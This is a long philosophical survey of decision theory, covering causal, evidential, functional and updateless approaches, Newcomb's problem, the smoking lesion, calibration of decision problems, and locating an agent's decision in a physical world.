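This means accepting that two causal decision theorists will get one point each when they could have had two. Causal decision theorists usually explain this by saying that some situations reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, agree that such situations exist. A predictor could reward only people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and that would be no reason to choose that way. But they think Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor responds only to which boxes it expects people to take, however they reach that decision.

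A causal decision theorist can also explain why cooperation between similar agents seems sensible while still treating the act as the thing decided. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that the agents could care about each other. If each computer valued the copy's points as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 4 if the copy cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting would be worth 3 and 2 respectively. Cooperating is then better whatever the copy does, even for an agent that intervenes on its act. Schwarz thinks he would design an agent this way for a world like ours. However, this doesn't help purely selfish agents like the two in the original case.

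### Spohn's early decision

From 1976, Wolfgang Spohn held that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he later came to find the complaint that the problem rewards irrationality self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box. He begins with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether she then drinks.

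An ordinary decision graph for this case includes the drinking, the scan, the illness and the reward, but not the decision itself. Spohn adds the decision as a separate variable, which he calls a decision situation. It consists of all the beliefs and desires that end in an intention. Graphs that include this variable are "reflexive". If she decides at noon, the scan is already over and she should not drink the toxin. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. She should then decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, and at noon she should drink the toxin without reconsidering.

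Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Ellery Eells had suggested that an unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision situation. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about this factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision situation the cause of both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box then causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. If we leave the decision situation out of the graph, we have to draw an arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn regards this arrow as a residue of the common cause, not as backward causation.

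He still considers himself a causal decision theorist because he doesn't use mere correlations. He agrees with the usual causal advice that a smoker who may carry the cancer gene should smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke.

Spohn needs the agent in Newcomb's problem to decide early, but she normally hears about the boxes only after the being has made its prediction. He suggests that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, people have settled beliefs on questions they have never considered, such as whether there are polar bears in Africa. Spohn admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. A person might also deliberate and find no earlier commitment, in which case the graph with a late decision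 would be correct and she should take both boxes. The advice therefore depends on when she decided, which the causal rule doesn't determine.

### Barnett's policies

Barnett doesn't need the agent to have made up her mind in advance. In his policy-based causal decision theory, the graph has one variable for the agent's act and another for her policy, which influences the act and may influence predictions too. The expected utility of an act a is

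U(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = πₐ)) u(o), summed over the outcomes o,

where πₐ is the proposition that she is the kind of agent who does a in this problem. An ordinary causal decision theorist can use the same graph and intervene on the act instead. Barnett argues that an agent who is free to choose an act in every problem is also free to choose her policy, since a policy is just a collection of problems paired with acts.

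We then have to say what the policy variable stands for in the physical world. Barnett says it stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which for a computer program would be its original source code. In a deterministic world, the initial state of the universe also determines what the agent will do, but Barnett excludes it because it doesn't implement her decision procedure. He thinks the agent controls her source code but not the person who wrote it.

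His test case is another dilemma between copies. In one version, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. In the other, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently design the same algorithm. With the payoffs above, the results are as follows.

| | Algorithm on the whiteboard | Independent designs |
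|---|---|---|
| What the policy variable stands for | the writing on the whiteboard | one student's design |
| Does it influence the copy? | yes | no |
| Value of cooperating | 2 | 2p |
| Value of defecting | 1 | 2p + 1 |
| Advice | cooperate | defect |

The two pairs of agents could be physically identical, and no one could tell from an agent's code which advice applies to it. Barnett concludes that a complete description of the dilemma must include the origin of the copies. This position is consistent, and a causal theorist should expect causal history to matter. It is less attractive to anyone who thought the agents should cooperate simply because they run the same program.

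The theory also needs a rule for how finely to divide policies. In Barnett's example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer. Anyone who registered last year gets a $100 discount, so signing gains $50 for those who registered and loses $50 for everyone else. If the buyer thinks the chance that she registered is p, signing is worth 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50, and she should sign only if p is at least one half. But if her policies include "register and sign", that policy is worth $50 and looks best even when she almost certainly forgot to register. Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they prescribe different present acts.

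A further question is whether the agent should take her observations into account. Suppose a psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $5 on tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $5. If she takes the result into account, paying loses her $5. If she evaluates the policy as though she didn't know the result, paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 5 = $499,997.50. Barnett thinks she should pay, but regrets that he has no compelling argument for paying in this case.

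### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares would have both of the students' pairs of agents cooperate. Under their functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory, an agent's decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome. They say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function that both compute. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 without affecting each other. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise hold that copies of a function agree for logical rather than causal reasons, so an agent that controls its own output also controls its twin's.

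An evidential decision theorist would instead count every correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar smoker, with a lesion in place of the gene. The agent should keep the probability of cancer fixed and smoke, because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision function. In Newcomb's problem she should take one box, because the being reasons about her decision function.

They support the distinction by imagining that someone is offered two binding commitments. An ordinary causal decision theorist would gladly commit to taking one box before the being makes its prediction, because this would very probably get her the million. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, however early the offer came, because it wouldn't improve her chance of survival. The two cases do differ, but an act-based theorist can explain the difference too, since the commitment to take one box causes the prediction,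 while the commitment not to smoke doesn't prevent the lesion.

### Separating the theories in one kind of graph

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal models to separate the ways in which the theories in this debate differ. These models have two layers. The lower layer contains ordinary variables, such as the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff. The upper layer contains a mechanism for each ordinary variable, which is itself a variable whose value sets how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is her decision rule, and in Newcomb's problem the mechanism for the prediction depends on that rule.

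In these models, an evidential theorist calculates expected utility by conditioning on the decision, a causal theorist by intervening on it, and a functional theorist by intervening in a graph whose arrows represent logical as well as causal dependence. Separately, a theory can be "updateful", meaning that the agent chooses her present act based on what she has observed, or "updateless", meaning that she chooses a whole decision rule without considering her observations.

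A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes separates these last two. A predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing the second box full.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
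| Updateful functional | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

Ordinary evidential and causal decision theory are in the top two rows, and MacDermott and colleagues put functional decision theory in the last. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both transparent boxes average $11,000. People who take only the second box when it is full, and take the $1,000 when it is empty, average $990,010.

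In the updateless causal row, choosing a policy leads an agent to take one box but not to cooperate with a copy. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a causal intervention on the policy as changing the result of compiling the source code on one computer. The other computer compiles the same code separately, so the intervention doesn't change its policy. Barnett places the policy variable at the source code itself and gets cooperation when both agents come from the same code. Two theorists can therefore agree that agents choose policies and that only physical causes count, but still give opposite advice about the same pair of computers.

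### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If the program in both rooms returns "defect", it is mathematically impossible for it to return "cooperate" on the same input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 7337. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares want agents to suppose something impossible when an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who cooperates here", which is true of some possible agents. He found no reason in their paper.

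If two students design their agents independently, one agent can suppose that it alone is a different kind of agent. The other agent then stays as it was, and the argument for cooperating disappears. If the agent instead supposes that the function they share has a different output, that output must be the same for both agents. Barnett proposes a compromise, which is to suppose that whichever procedure both agents use returns "cooperate". This is possible because both could have used a different procedure. But it requires holding fixed that they use the same one, and Barnett thinks nothing guarantees this when the students work independently.

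Yudkowsky and Soares reply that ordinary causal theorists also suppose impossible things, because they imagine the act changing while the decision function's output stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when we suppose someone takes one box, we also suppose that her decision function tells her to. If the agent is a computer, we could suppose that it runs a different program or malfunctions, and both are possible.

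A more serious difficulty is working out what would follow from an impossible supposition. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the program returns "defect", an agent that supposes otherwise could prove that cooperating would earn it a billion points. The agent would need some way to draw only the sensible conclusions. Schwarz adds that the resulting credences would be incoherent, because an agent that stays certain of basic arithmetic is committed to the program's real output as well as the supposed one. He also asks whether the program's outputs in other problems should stay fixed. If they don't, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

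According to Barnett, Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, since people manage to reason about logical claims they are unsure of. Barnett concedes that nobody has a precise analysis of causation either, and we don't hold that against causal decision theory. The comparison is reasonable, and in the dilemma between copies it is clear what the functional theorist wants us to imagine. But we can investigate causal effects by assigning acts or policies at random, while MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how observation and experiment could reveal the effects of a logical intervention.

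### When do two machines run the same algorithm?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might compute the negative of each answer, or it might run the same algorithm as ours in a country where the minus sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there is no fact, beyond the two physical processes, about whether the calculators run the same algorithm. If so, there is also no fact about whether the being in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's algorithm, and functional decision theory yields no definite advice.

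A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) answers that the calculators do run the same algorithm, because knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other will display. This answer handles the minus sign quite well. Suppose two computers run the same program, but one is wired to defect when the program returns "cooperate" and to cooperate when it returns "defect". An agent in the normally wired computer who knows about the wiring can calculate that cooperating would earn 0 and defecting would earn 3, without having to settle whether the other computer runs "the same" algorithm.

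But the test may include too much. MacAskill also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Knowing this predictor's guess would help an agent work out her own choice, although the predictor isn't running anything like her algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ignore mere statistical links like this one, so they would need a narrower test. MacAskill thinks any boundary would be arbitrary, because if we gradually made something like the lesion more like a reasoning agent, at some point a tiny physical change would switch the advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

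### Do the theories answer different questions?

MacAskill proposes applying causal decision theory to anything we might want to evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. He compares this with chess, where checkmate is the standard for winning but a player does better to follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. If so, act-based and policy-based theorists may both be correct.

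The two sets of calculations for the copies fit this view well. A professor deciding which algorithm to write on the whiteboard should write one that cooperates, because both agents will run it and get two points instead of one. Once the agents exist, either one gains a point by defecting.

Still, this doesn't give functional decision theorists everything they want. MacAskill's reasons for being a cooperator are causal. For example, there may be more dilemmas to come, or other people can tell what you are like. Neither reason applies when the students design their agents independently for a single dilemma. A student who applies MacAskill's theory should design an agent that defects, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would still recommend cooperating. They also intend their advice for the agent at the moment of choice, when it can't both cooperate and defect.

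*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), an online forum essay, offers a related compromise. It treats the reason to follow a good policy as something like cooperation with one's past self, and as separate from decision theory. One commenter objects that this gives up the argument about what "rational" means before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account. Abram Demski, in *Coherent Care*, also rejects the idea that the theories merely answer different questions.

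### What selects the variable?

Lewis's version of causal decision theory seems to settle what the agent is deciding. His dependency hypotheses concern her present options, and a disposition that she already had when the being scanned her isn't among them. This follows from the word "present", not from the principle that only causal effects matter, since Barnett accepts the same principle and applies it to a policy. We can't follow the instruction to hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence until we know what the choice is, so we can't use the instruction to identify it.

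We also can't assume that deciding always amounts to intervening. Stern argues in *Decision and Intervention* that agents should regard their decisions as interventions in some cases, think themselves unable to intervene in others, and be unsure in others. He thinks the details of Newcomb's problem can be filled in so that the agent should regard intervening as impossible.

A causal decision theorist would be reasoning in a circle if she tried to settle the matter by working out which variable it would be best to treat as her decision. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that shows why. A researcher has a copy of an AI agent's source code and can release a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher $150 each. The agent could stop the virus by paying the researcher $100. The researcher will release it only if he is confident, from studying the code, that the agent would pay. Before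 he decides, the agent can modify itself so that it would never pay.

If the agent intervenes on its act, the researcher's copy of the code and the probability p that he releases the virus are already fixed. Modifying itself has an expected cost of 150p, because it would suffer the full damage, and staying as it is has an expected cost of 100p, because it would pay. It therefore doesn't modify itself, and the researcher can predict this and release the virus. If the agent instead intervenes on its original source code, it can influence the researcher's copy too. A policy of refusing to pay then costs nothing, because he never releases the virus.

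The agent would therefore have to choose a variable before it could calculate whether changing its approach is worthwhile. Calling the variable a policy doesn't settle the answer. Soares and Fallenstein think a causal agent that chooses policies would still decline to modify itself, because the researcher's copy is causally independent of it by the time it decides. Barnett thinks it would modify itself, because he takes its policy to be the original code that the researcher copied.

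## Can every agent be placed in every decision problem?

In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the researcher releases the virus only if he concludes from the agent's code that the agent would pay. If he never misreads the code, an agent that would refuse never faces the virus. We can describe a case in which the virus has been released and the agent refuses, and ask whether refusing is rational, but no agent could be in that case. Some standard test cases for decision theories may have the same fault of stipulating facts that can't all be true of the agents supposed to face them.

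### The smoking lesion

The best-known example is the smoking lesion, a version of the smoking gene case. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, smoking itself is harmless, and the agent would enjoy smoking. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

| | Smoke | Don't smoke | Total |
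|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No lesion | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Share with the lesion | 69% | 3% | 20% |

Suppose smoking has a utility of 1 and having the lesion has a utility of −100. An evidential decision theorist who adopts these figures values smoking at about 1 − 69 = −68 and refraining at about −3, so she refrains. A causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the lesion.

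Suppose that all 1,000 people follow causal decision theory and have these desires. They all smoke, and 200 of them have the lesion, so 20% of smokers have it instead of the table's 69%. As Demski points out in *Coherent Care*, a causal decision theorist who knows what her theory recommends must doubt either the statistics or their relevance to people like her. Evidential decision theorists don't fit the table either, because they would all refrain, and 20% of non-smokers would then have the lesion instead of 3%.

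The table could be true of causal decision theorists who want different things. Suppose the lesion works by making people like smoking, so that 90% of carriers like it, 10% of everyone else does, and the rest dislike it. If those who like smoking smoke and the others don't, the frequencies match the table. But a woman who knows that she likes smoking should be 69% confident that she has the lesion, whether or not she smokes. Smoking then has an evidential value of −68 and refraining has −69, so the two theories agree that she should smoke.

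This is the tickle defence of evidential decision theory, so called because the agent notices an urge, or "tickle", from which she learns everything she could learn from her act. The defence depends on self-knowledge. Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), lists among the main ideas behind such a defence that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is sufficiently aware of all three. Some theorists have used mathematical models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that it works for some deliberative processes, and that an adequate understanding of rational deliberation leads to these processes.

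### Agents who make a description false

Nate Soares gives a starker example in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited email exchange from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital visit. In the example, she also knows that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits her.

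An evidential decision theorist reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. The description is then true of her, since only a ray would make her take the $100. A causal decision theorist takes the $100, which makes the description false. Whether the problem is consistent therefore depends on the agent. Anyone who can tell an evidential decision theorist such things about herself can control what she does. Soares thinks the purpose of running a decision theory on a machine is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. He therefore counts it in a theory's favour when an agent's following it makes a description of a bad outcome inconsistent.

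His correspondent suspects that problems with perfect predictors are often self-contradictory. They discuss XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

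| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Once the letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. The correspondent also finds it hard to see why someone holding the letter shouldn't pay. Soares answers that her decision can't affect the termites. It determines only whether the letter comes, and by refusing she makes "letter and no termites" impossible. The predictor still has to consider that combination to work out what she would do in it. Soares adds that the problem works equally well if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

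### Decision-points and decision problems

Demski develops Soares's idea into an account of what a decision problem is, starting from three views of what decision theory is for. On the advice stance, decision theory is the study of good advice, whatever the subject, and the best theory gives good advice on the widest range of choices. On the design stance, it aims to build decision procedures that choose well. On the naturalist stance, it tries to explain agency, which we observe in the world, so we should judge a theory by how much it helps us understand agents.

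An adviser can work with what Demski calls a decision-point, which consists of a subjective state and a set of available acts. The subjective state contains the agent's probabilities and utilities, plus causal information if the theory needs it. A decision-point is what most philosophers mean by a decision problem, and it is all that Lewis's formula requires. The smoking lesion is a valid decision-point, since an agent can coherently have credences of 69% and 3%.

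A designer also wants to know what would happen if she installed a particular procedure. Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and its utility, possibly with some randomness. The function can run the procedure on one or more decision-points and use the answers, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem might. But the function has no access to the procedure's code, so it can't reward an agent merely for following one theory rather than another.

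On this definition, we can check whether a procedure fits a problem. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs we give the procedure match what happens when we run it. In the smoking lesion, we give causal decision theory a figure of 69%, run it, and find that the true figure is 20%. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent a false description of her situation and then criticise her answer, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that calibrated and uncalibrated cases differ meaningfully.

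No procedure fits the lesion table if everyone starts from the same decision-point. A procedure takes only the decision-point as input, so carriers and non-carriers would smoke equally often, even if the procedure chose at random. To produce the table, the lesion would have to change what people believe or want, or override their choices.

### Two kinds of calibration

Demski offers two precise versions of calibration, which differ in how they treat predictors that imagine what an agent would do. They are easiest to compare in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where a perfect predictor fills the second box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that box full.

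*Observation calibration* links each use of the procedure to an observation, such as seeing that the second box is full. The procedure's probabilities must equal the true probabilities given that observation when that procedure is in use, unless the observation never occurs, in which case nothing is required. Every procedure passes this test in the transparent-box problem. An agent who would leave the $1,000 sees a full box, an agent who would take both sees an empty one, and in each case the box is as the agent sees it. The second agent never sees a full box, so it doesn't matter what she would have believed if she had. Demski concludes that the transparent-box problem is well defined and the smoking lesion is not.

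*Subjective-state calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever anything runs the procedure, including a predictor's simulation. The usual version of the transparent-box problem violates this requirement. When the predictor simulates an agent who would take both boxes, the simulated agent believes that the second box is full, but the real box will be empty. Demski fixes this by having the agent believe only that she sees what appears to be a full box, and assign the right probability to being in a simulation.

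With this repair, she can leave the $1,000 without ignoring what she sees. Suppose she has credence r that she is in the simulation, and she cares about how much the real agent gets. Leaving the $1,000 earns the real agent about $1,000,000 if she is simulated and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so she should leave it if r is above about 0.1%. In the predictor's problem, a procedure that leaves the money runs twice, once in simulation and once for real, so a natural value for r is one half. But this requires a rule for dividing credence between the two, and philosophers disagree about such rules. Demski considers this a disadvantage of the definition.

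### Are acts and policies different questions?

MacAskill proposed a compromise in which taking both boxes can be the right act even if it is right to be the sort of person who takes one. Demski rejects this. His argument from design is that decision theorists are trying to find good procedures, and we can test any two by running them on problems calibrated for both. In the transparent-box problem, procedures that leave the $1,000 end up with more money. If average performance is the standard, the right act is the one the right policy prescribes.

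This argument probably won't persuade anyone who accepts the compromise, because choosing a procedure to install is choosing a policy. Average performance also depends on which problems the agent will face. Schwarz points out that a disposition to take one box may also matter outside Newcomb's problem. A second being might give $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes from the first. This counts as a decision problem by Demski's definition, since the second being needs only the procedure's answer in the Newcomb case. Two-boxers do better in this problem. We need to know how common each problem is to say which procedure is better overall.

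Demski puts more weight on an argument from the naturalist stance. The agents we observe are collections of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, much as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water. Good advice therefore shouldn't make an agent's decisions work against one another. One way to make this precise is to rule out a procedure if another would be better when evaluated from some of the agent's decision-points and no worse when evaluated from the rest.

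This still allows an agent to take her observations into account. In the earlier example, a psychologist tosses a coin and pays $1,000,000 on heads if he predicts that the agent would pay $5 on tails. Demski allows her to refuse to pay after tails if she cares about the real world and not the one where the coin landed heads. He treats the result of the toss as part of her uncertainty about what she values. On this view, an agent with no such uncertainty should choose her whole policy in advance, and one who treats every fact as part of it should respond to everything she learns. Demski says he hasn't worked this picture out completely. If it is right, the choice between acts and policies depends partly on values that the agent has to supply.

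He also concedes that an updateless theory, which evaluates policies without using the agent's observations, needs an extra input, namely the prior probabilities it uses to evaluate them. A decision-point contains only the agent's present beliefs. Suppose the agent has seen the coin land tails. If the coin was fair, the policy of paying is worth almost $500,000. If the chance of heads was one in a million, the policy gains $1 on average from heads and loses almost $5 from tails, so she should refuse. Her present beliefs about the coin could be the same in both cases, because she knows that it landed tails.

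No procedure that looks only at the decision-point can do best in both cases, so the designer has to build a prior into it. Demski asks what that prior would be in real life, and which mathematical truths it should include. Causal and evidential decision theory don't have this problem, because they need only the decision-point, although for the causal theory this has to include causal information. (Demski mentions the option of putting the prior into the decision-point as well.)

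### Advice for agents who don't fit

Lewis had already considered a restriction like calibration and rejected it. In his 1981 paper, he accepted that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thought we could still ask what would be rational for "the partly rational agent", and that a decision theory shouldn't be limited to ideal cases.

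Demski attributes this view to the advice stance, since a designer wouldn't deliberately build a lack of self-knowledge into an agent. He accepts that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, but he would replace calibration with a theory of what agents can learn, including about their own behaviour. This is reasonable for someone designing a machine, but Lewis seems to be right about people. A woman who can't tell why she wants a cigarette still has to decide whether to smoke, and a theory that didn't apply to her would be an incomplete guide.

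In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz likewise sees little need for Newcomb problems to be realistic, as long as we have a clear idea of what facing one would be like. Huw Price argued in 1992 that we don't have a clear idea of this, because anyone who believes that the contents of the opaque box depend evidentially on her choice must also believe that they depend causally on it, even though the problem stipulates that they don't.

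People who agree that some problems are defective disagree about which ones. One commenter on Demski's essay finds the smoking lesion fairly well defined, because a carrier might have a strong urge to smoke and still resist it, so both options remain open. The same commenter finds the transparent-box problem defective, because the agent can't take both boxes if a perfect and honest predictor has filled the second. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) similarly argues that an agent who sees the million knows she must take one box, so it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what she should do.

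A small chance of error removes this difficulty. Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* considers a driver who gives people a lift to town only if he predicts that they will pay him. If his predictions are perfect, it is a contradiction to suppose that someone who never pays has reached town, and anything follows from a contradiction. But suppose he draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if he draws 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. If he draws 120, we can still imagine that he drew 1 and that someone who never pays got to town.

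We could repair the transparent-box problem in the same way, so that an agent who sees a full box could take either option. The smoking lesion is harder to repair. The commenter's version relies on an urge, and an agent who notices her urge may learn nothing more from her choice, so the disagreement between the theories disappears. Demski's contrast between the two problems therefore seems largely correct, at least for agents who know themselves well.

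Even with a perfect predictor, it can make sense to ask what an agent should do. In one reply to Leong, a being serves only meals it predicts the guest will eat. If it serves her something she dislikes, she can infer that she will eat it. But she would do better to be a guest who refuses such meals, because then the being would never serve them.

### Credences about one's own choice

Calibration and the tickle defence raise the question of what an agent may believe about her own choice while she is making it. In Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, the weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. The strong thesis's main defenders, Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi, restrict it to the choice she is making now, so she can still predict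 what she will choose next year.

Spohn argues that although we can normally measure someone's credence in a proposition by the odds at which she will bet on it, this doesn't work for the acts she is choosing between. Suppose an agent can do A, with a utility of 5, or B, with a utility of 8. If she is offered a bet that costs 90 and pays 100 if she does A, she should take it and do A, for a total of 15. If the bet instead costs 1 and pays 3, taking it and doing A would give her only 7, so she should refuse it and do B. If these choices revealed a credence in A, the first would suggest that it was at least 90%, and the second that it was no more than a third. But they show only how much she must gain to make A worth doing.

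Rabinowicz replies that some credences may not show up in betting behaviour. Joyce similarly thinks credences about one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. He agrees with Spohn and Levi that they should play no part in justifying an act, since "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. But he thinks they help explain how deliberation leads to action. As an option starts to look better, the agent becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence helps bring about that decision.

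Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the dispute is mostly about words. Joyce describes as a self-fulfilling belief what Frank Ramsey would have called an intention. Liu and Price find that both sides accept that an agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. Others see a real disagreement. Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the main arguments for the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction and suggests several uses for credences about options. Levi defends both the thesis and its importance for decision theory in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, his reply to Rabinowicz.

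The dispute affects which inputs a theory needs. The usual definition of P(S | A) divides P(AS) by P(A), so an evidential decision theorist who has no credence in A can't apply it. She could treat conditional credences as basic, as Ramsey did. Rabinowicz thinks this is enough for her theory, provided she doesn't have too many. In the smoking lesion, the table gives the chance of the lesion given each choice, and the chance of smoking with and without the lesion. An agent who adopts all four figures as her credences must be 26% confident that she will smoke. The description therefore includes a prediction of her choice, and if she decides to smoke, she has to give up at least one of the figures.

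Calibration can also cause trouble for evidential decision theory. If an agent is certain to choose one option, observation calibration gives the others a probability of zero, and the usual definition leaves their values undefined. One solution is that the agent never chooses an option with zero probability, but whoever describes the problem could then make her choose any option by giving all the others a probability of zero. Demski prefers to assume that her hand may tremble, so that every option has at least a tiny chance of being chosen.

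An agent's credences about what she will do can affect what causal decision theorists advise, even though they don't weight states by their probability given the act. In a case called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a woman will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and is waiting for her in the predicted city. Suppose surviving is worth 1,000 to her and the journey costs 1. If she has credence p that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1. If she trusts the prediction, p is also her credence that she will stay. So the more confident she is that she will choose one option, the better the other looks.

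According to MIRI's exchange, a program that followed the causal formula would crash or loop here. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius therefore developed versions of causal decision theory in which the agent looks for a stable state of belief. In this example, that state is p = 0.5005, where both options are worth 499.5. But Death will find her wherever she goes. Soares's correspondent concludes that if Death never fails, the agent must either have false beliefs about her own act or fail to choose the best response to her beliefs. Soares replies that this assumes causal decision theory's account of the best response. On functional decision theory, Death's prediction matches the agent's decision whatever she decides, so she should stay and avoid the journey.

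In some cases, the agent's initial credence about her own choice determines what causal decision theory ends up recommending. Fusco's woman in Hoboken became more and more confident of staying because she started 75% confident of it. If she had started at 50%, staying would have been worth $5 and going $7.50. On Skyrms's theory of deliberation, she would have become more and more confident of going, and taken the bus to Secaucus.

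## Can a decision be located in a physical description of the world?

A decision problem in Demski's sense has a gap where the decision procedure goes, so whoever writes it down has already decided which part of the world is the agent. By the most demanding standard of completeness, the theory itself would have to specify how to find the agent's decision in a full physical description of a world, and how to work out what would follow from each option.

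Soares and Fallenstein ask for slightly less, since someone still has to tell their ideal procedure which part of the world is the agent. Even with the agent identified, most of the problem remains. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare a man playing a video game with a robot acting in the world. The man can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and look for the presses that lead to the best result. The robot has no such function, because it is part of the environment it wants to change, and what it will choose is also a fact about that environment.

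### The missing action node

Suppose a delivery robot is choosing between two routes. A full physical description of it would list the states of billions of transistors, none of which is "the action". Someone could draw a boundary around some of the transistors and treat them as a single node in a causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to be hard when an agent spreads itself over several machines or uses parts that nobody thought belonged to it. They mention a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a crude radio, which picked up and amplified oscillations that computers nearby were giving off. A boundary around the intended components would have left out the computers that produced the signal.

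A single node can also leave out some of an agent's effects. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat and that needs more computation for some actions than for others. Suppose this agent is a robot that can save $10 in fuel by taking a route that is hard to calculate, but the calculation has a 5% chance of burning out a $1,000 chip. If the graph's only arrow runs from the choice of route to fuel use, the hard-to-calculate route looks $10 better, but it is $40 worse once we include the expected damage of $50.

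Someone who knows about the heat could add an arrow from the route to the temperature, but the heat comes from the computing that leads up to the choice. An intervention cuts the choice off from its causes, so in the altered graph the robot ends up on the difficult route without having calculated it. Soares and Fallenstein think some graphical model could probably handle cases like this, but they don't find it obvious how.

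### World programs

If we can't find the decision among the robot's physical parts, we could look for a computation instead. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats an agent as a program S that can read its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S at one or more points. The consequences of returning Y are what would happen in the world program if S returned Y on input X.

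The decision is then located wherever the world program runs S on X. This includes places where it runs a different program that always gives the same output, so copies and accurate predictions count as well. (The proposal became known as updateless decision theory. Like functional decision theory, it evaluates outputs instead of physical acts.)

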